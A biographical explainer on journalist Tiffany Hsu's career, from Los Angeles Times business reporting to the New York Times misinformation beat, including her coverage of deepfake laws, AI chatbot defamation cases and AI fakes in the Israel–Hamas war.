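# Tiffany Hsu: from business reporting to the New York Times misinformation beat

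## Who is Tiffany Hsu, and how did she become a business reporter?

Tiffany Hsu is an American journalist who covers false and misleading information for The New York Times, including who spreads it, how it travels and what people do to stop it. (She is not the Taiwanese actress of the same name.) Before she joined the Times's misinformation team in 2022, she covered various areas of business, first at the Los Angeles Times and then, from 2017, in New York.

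Hsu's beat, the subject she covers continuously, is loosely defined. PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, describes it in its profile *Tiffany Hsu* as "the quality of information and the many threats against shared facts". She follows conspiracy theories, false narratives, deepfake forums and influence campaigns (organised efforts, often by a state, to shift opinion while hiding who is behind them). She also writes about the defences: fact-checking, content moderation (platforms' decisions about which posts to remove or restrict), media literacy, tools for detecting AI-made material, and regulation.

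Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive, so a man who passes on a bogus health tip in good faith is not spreading disinformation. PEN America calls the group Hsu joined in 2022 the disinformation team, but "misinformation" fits the work better, since a reporter can often show that a claim is false long before she can show that anyone meant to deceive. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

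### Berkeley and the Los Angeles Times

The firmest dates for Hsu's early life come from Columbia University's announcement of her 2015 fellowship, *Columbia names 2015-16 Knight-Bagehot fellows*, which Roush (2015) posted on the business journalism site Talking Biz News. She was 29 in May 2015 and had graduated from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007. Columbia did not mention what she studied.

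PEN America credits her with "more than two decades" as a journalist, which seems too long for someone who got her degree in 2007 unless it includes work she did as a student. Like many American reporters, she may well have written for a campus paper or taken summer internships. But the short biographies from Columbia, PEN America and the Los Angeles Times don't mention any such work, or the year the Los Angeles Times hired her.

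By October 2010 she was working in the Los Angeles Times' business section. Two undated staff notes from the paper describe her at different points in her time there. One, titled *Tiffany Hsu*, introduces her as a general assignment reporter (one who covers whatever stories come up) with a focus on alternative energy. She also covered foreclosure rates, unemployment and small businesses, which were major news in California just after the 2008 financial crisis. The other note, which has the same title, calls her "a general assignment and restaurant reporter" and lists green energy among the topics she "has covered", so it is almost certainly the later one. Both include the joke that she "still refuses to give up her Nor-Cal pride", meaning her loyalty to northern California. KCRW, a public radio station in the Los Angeles area, has a page for her as a business reporter from the paper, which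 suggests that she also discussed her stories on air.

Her energy reporting shows how she handled a subject on which nearly everyone who supplied figures also had a commercial interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Solar industry shows it is gaining power*, from October 2010, ends with her email address, which is good evidence that she wrote it. The article was tied to Solar Power International, a trade show that expected at least 27,000 visitors at the Los Angeles Convention Center, up from a thousand in its first year, 2003. Several studies of the industry came out the same week, and Hsu told readers near the top of the article that they were "all timed to the solar trade show" and that their outlook was "rosy".

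She then cited a count by the Solar Foundation, a nonprofit group in Washington, of 93,000 people working in solar energy in the United States. More than half of the companies in the foundation's study expected to hire over the next year, which would add about 24,000 jobs and increase the workforce by 26%. According to other forecasts, the year's new installations would produce twice as much electricity as the previous year's, enough for 200,000 more homes.

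Much of the rest came from Rhone Resch, president of the Solar Energy Industries Association. Hsu noted that his association was co-sponsoring the show in the same sentence as his claim that the domestic market had grown by more than 50% a year for a decade. Growth at that rate multiplies a market more than fiftyfold in ten years. Resch also told her that the largest installations had gone from 500 kilowatts to over 500 megawatts, a thousandfold jump, and that there was "literally no limit" to solar's growth in the country. Hsu included no outside engineer or economist to test these claims, and in that respect the story is fairly ordinary trade-show coverage.

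Hsu put the less encouraging facts at the end. The association estimated that California held well over half of the American industry's $6 billion in value, but other states were courting solar companies, and the show was about to leave for Dallas, Orlando and Chicago. Asian and German firms had booths at the show. According to the research group Solarbuzz, four fifths of that summer's crystalline silicon cells, the part of a panel that turns light into electricity, came from Chinese and Taiwanese manufacturers. Hsu did not connect this figure to the jobs forecast, though it affects which jobs the industry could create in the United States. American companies can hire people to install panels wherever the cells come from, but jobs making the cells depend on where the factories are.

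### Restaurants and the minimum wage

Hsu's restaurant coverage was often lighter. In September 2011 she wrote a post for one of the paper's blogs, *Five Guys, In-N-Out beat out McDonald's, Burger King in poll*, about how diners ranked the big chains. McDonald's came last for the quality, taste and nutritional value of its food but did well on speed and on accommodating children. Taco Bell did worst on friendliness and best on overall value. Chipotle led on eco-friendly practices, and Hsu included a video about organic farming that the chain had just released, with Willie Nelson singing.

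Two years later the same companies faced a labour dispute. Fast-food workers had walked out in New York in November 2012 to demand $15 an hour and the right to unionise, and on 29 August 2013 the protests reached Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *Fast-food workers protest for higher wages in Los Angeles* (2013) opens at 6 a.m. outside a Burger King in South Los Angeles, with dozens of marchers and signs reading "Burgers and Lies". It ends with Hsu's Twitter handle and the email address of her colleague Alana Semuels, so the two presumably shared the reporting.

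The story attributes its wage figures to the Service Employees International Union, whose organisers helped to run the protest. The union counted 181,595 fast-food workers in the Los Angeles area, earning a median wage of $9 an hour. Citing a Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculator, it said an adult there with one child needed to earn $23.53 an hour, working full time, to afford basic necessities. The story does not point out that the strikers were demanding less than two thirds of that. The International Franchise Association, speaking for employers, called the workers' goals "unrealistic". It argued that individual franchise owners, not corporate headquarters, set wages, and that many owners had thin margins, so a mandated rise would mean higher prices, fewer customers and lost jobs.

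By December, only Hsu's handle appeared at the foot of the story. The Los Angeles Times' *Fast-food workers rally nationwide for higher wages* (2013) again starts before sunrise, this time with more than 100 people at a McDonald's in the Florence neighbourhood. Its first sentence includes the industry's complaint that the campaign was trying "to replace fact with fiction". Keyana McDowell, a 20-year-old cashier and drive-through operator, told Hsu that she earned $8 an hour for about seven hours a day, or about $56 a day before tax. Rob Green, who headed the National Council of Chain Restaurants, said in a statement that the vast majority of restaurant workers, apart from teenagers and some part-timers, earned more than the starting wage.

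Those two claims could both be true, although they seem to conflict. California's minimum wage was then $8, so a worker on $8.50 earned more than the starting wage but was still very poorly paid. The union's median of $9 is also consistent with what Green said. Hsu contrasted the worker's wage with the executive's generalisation without explaining how they could be reconciled.

Hsu did check who was in the crowd, which neither side had much reason to volunteer. Green had dismissed the protests as "choreographed street theater directed by Big Labor". At the second rally of the day, outside a McDonald's in Silver Lake, Hsu reported that an informal poll of the crowd found roughly as many organisers and supporters as workers, and that many of those present had also been at the morning's protest. The poll was crude, and she gave no numbers for it, but it told readers something about who was striking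 and partly supported Green's criticism, even though she had given the workers so much room.

Hsu was inconsistent about telling readers the political leanings of her sources. In December she cited a forecast from the Employment Policies Institute, which she called "right-leaning". Using census data on about 2.5 million fast-food workers whom a $15 wage would affect, the group concluded that 460,000 jobs would be lost, more than 50,000 of them in California. That is nearly one job for every five workers affected. The story has no rival estimate from an economist who expected smaller losses; Michael Pollan, who writes about food, speaks for the workers' side. In August, she and Semuels had taken figures on the age of minimum-wage workers (35 on average, with 88% aged 20 or over) from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank with the same initials. They gave it no political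 label and got its name slightly wrong.

By the spring of 2015 Hsu had moved again, to the California economy beat, where she wrote about labour, employment and trade. According to Columbia's announcement, she had previously covered retail, restaurants and alternative energy, including stories on data breaches and food safety recalls.

It also credits her with a "Best in Business" prize in 2014 from the Society of American Business Editors and Writers, for coverage of small business in California. The prize probably belongs to the round announced on 2 March 2015, which was for stories published in 2014, as Roush (2015) reported in *SABEW announces Best in Business Awards*. When the society announced its previous round in February 2014, the Los Angeles Times (2014) named five of its own writers as winners or finalists, and Hsu was not among them, though the newspaper's list may have been incomplete.

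### Columbia

Hsu left Los Angeles for New York in 2015 to take up the Knight-Bagehot Fellowship, a Columbia programme for mid-career business journalists. It began in 1975 and is named after John and James Knight, the brothers who founded the Knight Foundation, and Walter Bagehot, the Victorian economist who edited The Economist. Columbia's announcement lists nine fellows in her class, from employers including the BBC, Bloomberg and the Brazilian business daily Valor Econômico. Like Hsu, two of the others had covered clean energy.

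The Knight-Bagehot fellowship mainly gives journalists nine months away from deadlines, starting in August. For the class after Hsu's, Columbia paid full tuition and a living stipend of $55,000, according to *Knight-Bagehot program names 2016-17 fellows* (Roush, 2016). Fellows took graduate courses at Columbia's schools of business, law, and international and public affairs, and attended special seminars with scholars and business experts. A year later, the stipend was $60,000 and applicants needed at least four years' experience, according to *Columbia names Knight-Bagehot fellows for 17-18* (Roush, 2017). The stipend was still $60,000 in 2023, according to *Columbia Announces 2023-2024 Knight-Bagehot Fellows in Economics and Business Journalism* (2023).

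The Knight-Bagehot Fellowship appeals to reporters who have picked up finance on the job. They can learn to read a balance sheet alongside people who will go on to run companies, and question executives in seminars without having to file a story that evening. They also join a useful network of more than 460 alumni, according to Columbia Journalism School's *The Knight-Bagehot Fellowship Announces the Class of 2026-2027* (2026). A Knight Foundation endowment funds the fellowship, and foundations and companies support annual tuition scholarships. The school lists among its past supporters The New York Times as well as Goldman Sachs, Citadel and JPMorganChase, all firms that business reporters write about.

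Hsu stayed at Columbia for a master's degree in business administration (MBA). The fellowship announcements list courses but no degree, and she did not finish hers until 2017, so she appears to have spent about a year there beyond the fellowship. Few reporters get an MBA, which is expensive and meant for managers, but it covers the accounting, finance and marketing that a business reporter otherwise has to take on trust from the people she interviews.

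Two weeks after Hsu finished, Ellen Pollock, the business editor of The New York Times, announced her hiring in a staff memo, which Talking Biz News published. Pollock wrote that Hsu had covered the California economy, retail, and food and drink in Los Angeles. She also listed drones, trucks, mergers and personal finance, and joked that, as far as she could tell, Hsu had written about everything. That was a fair description of a general assignment reporter, and it suited the job Pollock gave her, which would start with breaking news.

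## How did she move from business and advertising to misinformation?

Hsu covered business for her first five years at The New York Times, starting with breaking news and then covering advertising for the media group. In mid-2022 she joined the misinformation team. Ellen Pollock, the business editor who had hired her, and Pui-Wing Tam, the technology editor, announced the move in a staff memo that Talking Biz News published. They recalled her stories on a surge in shopping right after Christmas, the trouble over Johnson & Johnson's baby powder, the struggles of Subway's franchisees, and computer-generated influencers. Only the influencer story is obviously related to her later beat, though the baby powder story was also largely about what a company knew and what it told the public.

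### Baby powder

Hsu and Roni Caryn Rabin, a health reporter, published the baby powder story on 14 December 2018. Nearly 12,000 women had sued Johnson & Johnson, most of them claiming that talc, the powder's main ingredient, had caused their ovarian cancer. Some plaintiffs had begun to argue that the talc contained asbestos, a mineral known to cause cancer. In July 2018 a jury accepted that argument and awarded 22 women $4.69 billion.

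Rabin and Hsu worked from court documents, public records requests, and interviews with scientists and lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *Asbestos in baby powder is part of new legal front*. The internal memos they found went back to 1971, when a Johnson & Johnson executive warned that asbestos could contaminate the talc and recommended an "upgrade" in quality control. Two years later, according to KFF Health News' *Investigation Reveals Johnson & Johnson Knew About Asbestos In Its Talcum Powder* (2018), another executive wrote that the company should no longer assume its mines were asbestos-free.

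The reporters also reconstructed a dispute over a test for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1970s Seymour Lewin, a chemist at New York University, examined 11 samples of Johnson & Johnson's powders. Aviam Elkies, a doctoral student who worked with Lewin, told the Times that more than half had contained asbestos. The company then hired its own scientist to inspect the material, and Lewin's final report found no asbestos in most of the samples and called two results inconclusive. Elkies also said that the company had funded his work and revoked his scholarship when it learned the results. A lawyer for the company replied that Elkies had tested talc from mines it did not use, and that it knew of no evidence for the scholarship story. Elkies's account rested mostly on his memory of events more than 40 years earlier. The memos are better evidence, and one showed that the company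 had urged the FDA to block the release of an unfavourable test.

Johnson & Johnson responded the next day that the documents had been public for years and that plaintiffs' lawyers had revived a disproven theory. It complained that the Times had left out FDA tests in the 1970s and in 2008–09 that found no asbestos, and had ignored studies of tens of thousands of women that found no link with cancer. If the Times did omit the tests, that complaint is fair, because readers needed them to judge the memos. But a test that finds no asbestos is weak evidence about other batches from other decades. The memos also have limits, since they show what worried the executives but not how much asbestos reached any customer.

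Reuters published its own investigation of the documents the same day, and CNN linked that report to a 10% fall in Johnson & Johnson's shares, which wiped out close to $40 billion. The company responded with full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Science. Not sensationalism." It bought one in the Times, according to KFF Health News' *Johnson & Johnson Launches Defensive Measures Against Accusations* (2018).

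### Subway

A Subway franchisee owns a sandwich shop and pays to run it under the chain's name and rules. By 2019 the chain had about 24,000 restaurants in the United States, some only blocks apart. Opening one could cost as little as $15,000, which attracted immigrants and other people without much capital. Regional managers called development agents recruited the franchisees and sent inspectors to their shops. Many agents also owned Subways in the same territory, so they were sending inspectors to their own competitors.

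*Subway Got Too Big. Franchisees Paid a Price* ran in the Times on 30 June 2019. Inspectors said that Subway agents had sent them to fail particular shops, for faults as small as a handprint on a window, and the agent often took over the business afterwards, according to Restaurant Dive. InsideHook noted that one inspector used the phrase "hit man" for the role. Another, Rebecca Husler, had worked for an agent in Northern California. She said that his own "stores were to pass", while the people he wanted gone "were to fail out of the system", as quoted in Franchise Grade's *New York Times Investigates Subway’s Abuse of Franchisees* (2019). The inspectors' accounts are the strongest part of the story because inspectors who describe rigged inspections are admitting to a part in them, whereas owners who lose a shop have reason to blame somebody else.

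The story also included figures from John Gordon, a restaurant consultant, who calculated from company disclosures that Subway began 29 legal actions per 1,000 franchisees in 2018, mostly arbitrations (private hearings that replace a court case). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Subway Gets Into Bitter Battle With Store Owners* (2019) reports that the combined figure for McDonald's, Dunkin' Donuts, Pizza Hut, Burger King and Wendy's was 1.4. The New York Post had counted 702 arbitrations by Subway in 2017 and one by McDonald's. Subway's 702 cases across 24,000 restaurants also come to about 29 per 1,000, but Gordon's rate is for franchisees, who can own more than one shop. Neither count shows how many of Subway's cases were justified.

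Hsu reported the story with at least one colleague and discussed it on 19 July 2019 on Money Talking, a programme on New York public radio station WNYC. The guest host, Ilya Marritz, introduced the investigation, in which Subway shop owners said they had lost their shops over cucumbers cut too thick and smudges on glass doors. They also said the company's leadership rarely responded when they appealed.

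The trade press accounts of the article include no reply from Subway. In 2021 an anonymous group of franchisees raised the complaint again in an open letter to one of the chain's main owners, asking her to bar agents from buying shops that their own inspections had closed. Subway answered that the letter did not represent "the vast majority" of its franchisees, according to *‘Subway is not for sale,’ quick-service brand states* in Nation's Restaurant News. The company later began to move away from the agent system. A spokesperson told Restaurant Business that the goal was to coach franchisees and increase their sales and profits, whoever managed the territory.

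### Influencers who do not exist

An influencer is someone whose following on social media is worth money to advertisers. A computer-generated influencer is a character that a company designs to attract such a following. The best known is Lil Miquela, whom the company Brud created in 2016 (WBUR, 2024). By 2019 she had several autotuned pop songs and an Instagram account full of styled pictures with expensive brands, as *Ceci n'est pas une Influencer* (de Koning, 2019) describes.

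Advertisers liked these characters because people responded to them. In The Drum's *Even better than the real thing?* (2020), one person in the business claimed an engagement rate (roughly, how often followers like or comment on a post) about three times that of a human influencer. A fashion retailer handed its Instagram account to Daisy, an avatar it had designed for a styling app. Its marketing director said of his own campaign that Daisy's friendly tone had brought in more followers.

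De Koning quotes a definition in which marketers already described such characters as "built on artificial intelligence". The Drum made the technology sound less grand, calling Lil Miquela "a collection of pixels and pithy copy". This was still an advertising story, but it involved deception. Some followers know that Lil Miquela is a drawing, while others may take her for a real young woman who likes her clothes, and the advertiser profits from both groups.

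### Vaccines and the Mirror Award

Hsu was still in the media group in the summer of 2021, when the Times published three articles about vaccine misinformation that won her and Sheera Frenkel, a technology reporter in San Francisco, a Mirror Award. Syracuse University's Newhouse School of Public Communications founded the awards in 2006 for reporting on the media industry, and journalists and journalism teachers choose the winners. Hsu and Frenkel won the category for stories on media coverage of "Disinformation/Misinformation Regarding Vaccine and Mask Mandates" at a ceremony in New York on 8 June 2022, according to Loughlin (2022), in *Newhouse School Announces Winners in 2022 Mirror Awards Competition*.

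One of the winning articles, "Despite Outbreaks Among Unvaccinated, Fox News Hosts Smear Shots", was about cable television. Another, "The Most Influential Spreader of Coronavirus Misinformation Online", profiled one doctor. The last, "How Local Media Spreads Misinformation From Vaccine Skeptics", covered small news outlets and radio stations.

The pair shared the prize, but Hsu alone wrote the Fox News article, which also appeared under the slightly different headline *Fox News Hosts Smear Covid Vaccine, Despite Outbreaks Among Unvaccinated* (Hsu, 2021). It combined media and misinformation reporting by examining how a television company's stars talked to their audience. Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center told Hsu that constant exposure to doubts about vaccines could "anchor" viewers in a decision not to have one, according to Penn Today.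 Axios' *Vaccine misinformation spreads to every kind of media* (2021) reports a study from the same centre, which found that people who relied on conservative media were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about the vaccines. That fits Jamieson's argument, but people who already distrust vaccines may also prefer those channels.

Fox host Sean Hannity objected on air on 22 July to what he called attempts to "paint us as a dangerous anti-vaccine network" (transcribed by Media Matters, 2021). He was complaining about the liberal press in general and did not mention Hsu in that passage. He had a point about himself, since he had urged viewers to take the pandemic seriously that week and had endorsed vaccines before. But the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) pointed out that right after his programme that Monday, a guest on Laura Ingraham's show called the idea of a "pandemic of the unvaccinated"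 a lie.

Frenkel wrote *The Most Influential Spreader of Coronavirus Misinformation Online* (2021) without Hsu, according to its byline. It is about Joseph Mercola, an osteopathic physician with a supplements business in Florida. The Times had counted more than 600 articles on Facebook in which he cast doubt on Covid vaccines. Mercola denied spreading false information, sent the paper a legal notice and threatened to sue, according to Marco News' *Cape Coral supplements mogul who got $132K tax break from city cited* (2021).

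Mercola demanded a retraction in *NY Times Names Dr. Mercola Most Influential Superspreader*. He wrote that the FDA had never fined him, though Frenkel had reported multimillion-dollar fines, and that she had failed to verify a vitamin D paper he had sent her a link to. Both complaints are specific and can be checked, and Marco News mentions an FDA warning to him but no fine. His argument against the headline is weaker because it relies on his absence from a list of the top Facebook posts about vaccines over one month. That list covered every kind of post, including ordinary television news, so it could not be used to rank people who spread falsehoods.

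Other journalists criticized the article that Frenkel and Hsu wrote together. It reported that small news outlets were running false claims about vaccines, often unknowingly. Its examples included the websites the Freedom's Phoenix and the Atlanta Business Journal, which had published Mercola's articles. Ken Doctor, a news industry analyst, told Frenkel and Hsu that small outlets had fewer staff and less oversight than before and relied on free material from the internet (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2021).

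Ed Miller, editor of The Provincetown Independent, called this "sloppy reporting". He wrote that ten minutes of research would have shown that the Freedom's Phoenix was a national propaganda operation run by a libertarian radio host, not a local news site. Kennedy (2021), in *A community journalist nails The New York Times on COVID misinformation*, looked at the site and agreed. Frenkel and Hsu had warned readers about sites that only pretend to be local news, but had not included these two. The mistake weakens their explanation as well as their description, because a shortage of staff does not explain why such a site publishes propaganda.

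Their radio example is stronger. *Coast to Coast AM*, a talk show on 640 local stations with nearly three million weekly listeners, had interviewed several prominent opponents of vaccines. Writing in Common Dreams (2021), Tim Karr of the campaign group Free Press welcomed the reporting but wanted more on how one programme came to air on so many stations. He blamed deregulation. Clear Channel, later iHeartMedia, owned 43 radio stations before a 1996 law relaxed ownership limits, and more than 1,200 at its height.

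### Joining the team

In their memo, Pollock and Tam wrote that they had wanted someone with "big ideas, a penchant for digging and toughness" and had found her close by. They cited the Mirror Award as proof that she could cover misinformation. John Koblin, a media reporter who had worked with her on dozens of stories, called her "the dream teammate". Colleagues usually praise each other in such announcements, but the number of stories they shared suggests that he liked working with her.

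The memo is undated, but it was sent on a Tuesday and says Hsu had "just won" the award. The ceremony was on a Wednesday, so the memo probably went out no earlier than 14 June 2022. Hsu was to work from San Francisco with two other reporters on the beat, Steven Lee Myers and Stuart A. Thompson.

Myers was a foreign correspondent who had reported from Moscow, written a biography of Vladimir Putin and just finished serving as Beijing bureau chief. He too would work from San Francisco, according to the memo announcing his appointment, published in Talking Biz News. In an interview with PEN America after the 2024 election, he said that a reporter's job was to find out what people think and reflect it accurately, not to talk them out of it.

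Thompson came from graphics and data. He was graphics director of The Wall Street Journal and then built a visual journalism team for the Times's Opinion section, where he also reported on what he heard in a chat room of the QAnon conspiracy movement, according to Editor & Publisher. He wanted to focus more narrowly on a subject he was "increasingly obsessed with", he wrote in a post that Roush quotes in *Thompson to cover disinformation for NY Times tech team*. Neither man had Hsu's years of reporting on companies and advertising.

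Davey Alba, another Times reporter who had covered online disinformation, left for Bloomberg in 2022 (Alba, *Davey Alba*). Pollock and Tam did not mention Alba and wrote that they had been looking "to add to" the team, so there is no good reason to call Hsu a replacement. Other newsrooms were also hiring reporters to cover disinformation. NPR, the American public radio network, hired Lisa Hagen for its disinformation beat in July 2022 (WRVO, 2022).

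Hsu had started before the announcement. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, and one of her first stories for the team debunked rumours about the attack. According to Poynter (2022), people claimed that the shooting was a "false flag" (an attack staged to blame someone else) and that the gunman, a US citizen, was an illegal immigrant. Others posted pictures of three different trans women and said that each was the gunman. BBC's *Texas shooting* reported that the women received a barrage of abuse and that some American politicians repeated the claim.

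Her other early story was about Jordie Jordan, an online gamer whose picture kept appearing in false reports of his death, according to the summary in Flipboard's *Don’t Believe Everything You Read About the Man in This Photo* (2022). The hoaxers called him Bernie Gores. *No, CNN didn’t report that the same man died in Afghanistan* (Putterman, 2022) traces the name back to August 2020, when "Gores" was supposedly missing after an explosion in Beirut. A year later, a fake CNN account announced his death in Afghanistan. Later false reports said he had died in Ukraine and then in Uvalde. After Uvalde, a Facebook user posted two of the false reports side by side as proof that CNN was reusing "crisis actors", people who supposedly pretend to be victims of staged attacks. CNN had not reported any of the deaths.

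## What has she covered since 2022, and where does AI come in?

This account relies on what universities, other news outlets and Hsu herself have said about her New York Times articles, because the articles themselves were not available. AI is only part of her beat. In *Confronting Disinformation in the Digital Age*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion from late 2023, she said her team worked with the paper's politics, climate, technology and foreign desks because false stories can turn up in any subject. At the time, she had a story coming out about China and disinformation in Taiwan and was working on another about the COP28 climate summit.

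### Deepfakes and the law

In January 2023 Hsu wrote about how governments were responding to deepfakes. China had issued rules the month before. According to KrASIA's *Changing faces*, the rules call for consent, disclosure and checks on users' identity, and require AI-made media to carry an identifier such as a watermark.

That July, Hsu discussed deepfake policy on *Distrust of Everything* (2023), a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She called many of the current proposals "pretty toothless", partly because AI experts had told her that politicians saw the threat but didn't fully understand the technology, and so wrote rules that were too broad. She added that even a well-aimed law is almost impossible to enforce when the people who make deepfakes are anonymous. She also doubted that labels would help much, because anyone can take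 a screenshot that leaves the label out.

Under laws passed before 2023, Australia's online safety regulator can order the removal of deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and Singapore's authorities can order corrections to deepfakes that affect the public interest, as IAPP's *Artificial illusion* explains. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats deepfakes as a limited risk, so it mainly requires disclosure. *The deepfake blindspot in AI governance* (2025) argues that systems used for impersonation or mass misinformation should be classed as high risk, which would make controls and audits compulsory.

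The United States has no general federal law on deepfakes, though the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Both parties ran deepfake advertisements before the 2026 midterms, with Republicans doing so more eagerly, according to Biometric Update's *US criticizes allies’ deepfake laws as other countries tighten AI controls*. The US government has also objected to other countries' rules. When South Korea moved to impose heavy fines on news outlets for false material that causes verifiable damage, including deepfakes, an American under secretary of state called it a "censorship bill".

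So "toothless" is less true than it was, at least for sexual images. Several of these laws put the duty on a platform or publisher, which a regulator can find even when the creator is anonymous. They help less when the creator is abroad and the victim wants that person punished. A 2024 United Nations convention on cybercrime lets a country claim jurisdiction over offences against its nationals wherever they happen, but several countries, including the United States, had yet to ratify it when *Across Nations, Across Identities* assessed it.

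### False claims about real people

Many of the people Hsu talked to in 2023 expected lawsuits against people who made defamatory AI content to deter others in a way that legislation could not. Her next AI story was about a related problem, in which a chatbot produces a falsehood without anyone intending to defame someone.

Hsu's story *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* appeared in August 2023. Its main example was Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician who had spent ten years in the European Parliament and was international policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. The year before, an AI system had called her a terrorist.

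People have since tried suing, with little success. In *Defamation in the AI Age*, Lambert (2025) found only a handful of reported cases by October 2025, one of which had led to a thoroughly reasoned decision. In that case, the journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023 and lost in May 2025.

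The judge ruled against Walters for three reasons, each sufficient on its own. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had repeatedly warned about errors, and Riehl established within 90 minutes that it was false. Second, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. He had no evidence of negligence, and as a public figure he had to meet the harder test of actual malice, which means publishing something while knowing it is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is true. Third, he admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

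Schaake would face much the same obstacles in an American court. She is a public figure, and the more absurd the accusation, the easier it is to argue that nobody believed it. The most similar case is that of Jeffery Battle, a technologist whom Microsoft's Bing confused with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. He sued for $25 million, and the court sent the dispute to arbitration. The activist Robby Starbuck had more success. He sued Meta over a claim that he had taken part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and they settled within four months.

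Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim than any of them. It sued Google after an AI answer wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says customers left after seeing the answer. If it can prove that, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. In October 2025, the parties were still arguing about which court should hear the case.

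### AI fakes in the Israel–Hamas war

In October 2023 Hsu and Stuart A. Thompson wrote about AI in the war between Israel and Hamas. Hsu told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that the story was about the technology becoming so easy to get that people could question whether anything was real, rather than about convincing fakes having "inundated" everyone. She and Thompson had asked academics, detection companies and other specialists to examine particular images for signs of AI, such as blurry fingers or illegible lettering.

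Fact-checkers found much the same. Most of the images and videos they had debunked were real footage from somewhere else, such as Syria or Turkey, or from earlier fighting in Gaza, according to Poynter (2023). Mike Caulfield, who studies online information at the University of Washington, pointed out that wars leave plenty of footage to misrepresent, so nobody needs to make more. Three weeks later, *Fact check* (2023), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, quoted an expert at the European Digital Media Observatory who also saw few AI images compared with old ones being reshared misleadingly.

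Some AI fakes did circulate, including a picture of a father with five children in front of rubble that drew hundreds of thousands of views. In another of DW's examples, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, shared a photograph said to show the burned body of a baby, and Jackson Hinkle, an anti-Israel influencer, replied that AI had made it. Hinkle posted a screenshot from an online detector as proof, and his claim drew more than 20 million views. But Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, found no sign of AI in the photograph, and when DW's fact-checkers ran it through the same detector, they got the opposite result.

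Hinkle's claim would have sounded ridiculous ten years earlier. Once people know that a computer can produce a realistic photograph, anyone can quickly dismiss a real one as fake, while an expert needs time to show that it is authentic. Researchers call the advantage this gives to dishonest people the liar's dividend. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, who was on the panel with Hsu, said his organisation saw false claims of AI far more often than AI itself. A count of debunked fakes doesn't include this harm, because the image is real.

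AI detectors make things worse when people treat their results as proof. Hsu and Thompson had tested several earlier in 2023, and she told CSIS about one of their test images, an AI-made picture of a Neanderthal some 20 feet tall standing beside two ordinary people. None of the detectors recognised it as AI on the first pass.

Hsu's emphasis changed over a few months in 2023. In July she said that AI's effect on misinformation was "all about scale and realism". By October, Poynter could fairly write that the predicted rise in quantity and quality remained unproven, and her account of the war story was mainly about doubt. A year later, PEN America's *Political disinformation is everywhere* covered a discussion in which she talked about the many AI pictures inspired by false stories about Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio. The pictures would not fool anyone familiar with the technology,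 but Hsu thought they did damage anyway because they made the targeting of those immigrants look like a joke.

### Answering critics

Hsu told the Council on Foreign Relations that critics accuse reporters on her beat of being "agents or affiliates of the government", and that many of these reporters face harassment and threats. She said checking a story sometimes took her longer than reporting it, and that she and her colleagues often discuss whether an article will inform readers about a falsehood or just spread it further.

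Two audience members gave the panel more reasonable criticisms. Valentina Barbacci said she no longer trusted fact-checkers, because some claims they had labelled conspiracy theories turned out to be true. Hsu largely accepted the difficulty. She said truth on her beat is rarely "cut and dry", so her team tries to tell readers what most of the evidence seems to show and how they reached that conclusion, and avoids calling something a fact unless they can back it up completely.

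Gustave Lipman asked what the media had learned from failing to treat Hunter Biden's laptop as a real story. The New York Post had published material from the laptop, which belonged to Joe Biden's son, shortly before the 2020 election, and many people dismissed it as likely Russian disinformation. Hsu replied that her team was planning for the 2024 elections and relying on expert sources, many of whom were under political pressure. She did not mention the laptop, which was the harder question because expert opinion had helped mislead people about it.

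### The White House and the historical record

In April 2025 Hsu wrote about information disappearing from government websites under President Trump, and discussed it on the radio in WNYC's *Is the White House Erasing History?* The host, Brian Lehrer, suggested it was a story about "missing information", and she agreed.

Her reporting was mostly about specific deletions. The White House website no longer had its profiles of past presidents or its section on the Constitution, though a spokeswoman told her they might come back. Arlington National Cemetery had removed a section on notable women from its website, including a profile of the first American woman to vote legally. After Utah's Republican lieutenant governor complained, that profile returned, but the section did not. Hsu said that many of the changes were small edits to pages that stayed online, and that people often would not know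 about them without the Internet Archive, which saves old copies of web pages.

Archivists and librarians told Hsu that authoritarian governments had started out in the same way. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, called the new version of truth "the most profound danger we have ever faced as a country". Her sources disagreed about the motive. Some suspected malice, some thought incompetence might explain it, and others saw a mixture of the two.

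Hsu began cautiously too. When Lehrer asked what vision of American history the administration wanted, she said it was "hard to say exactly", and when a caller suspected technology companies of complicity, she answered that the government could edit its own pages. She became more definite as the programme went on. She said the administration was "actively trying to craft something that's new" and that its pressure on libraries, universities and law firms was working. She also said no compromise would persuade it to restore the references to transgender people it had removed from the Stonewall National Monument's page.

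The deletions are well documented, and anyone can check them against archived copies. There is less evidence about the motive. Hsu acknowledged that every new president changes some web pages. She also said everyone she interviewed considered the scale unprecedented, but most of them were people whose job is to preserve records, and they had good reason to be worried.

### Voters and chatbots

On 10 September 2026 the Times published Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections*, about an MIT project to record what AI systems tell people about elections. One of its leaders, Chara Podimata, told her that "we know relatively little" about this information or how it differs between groups of users. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

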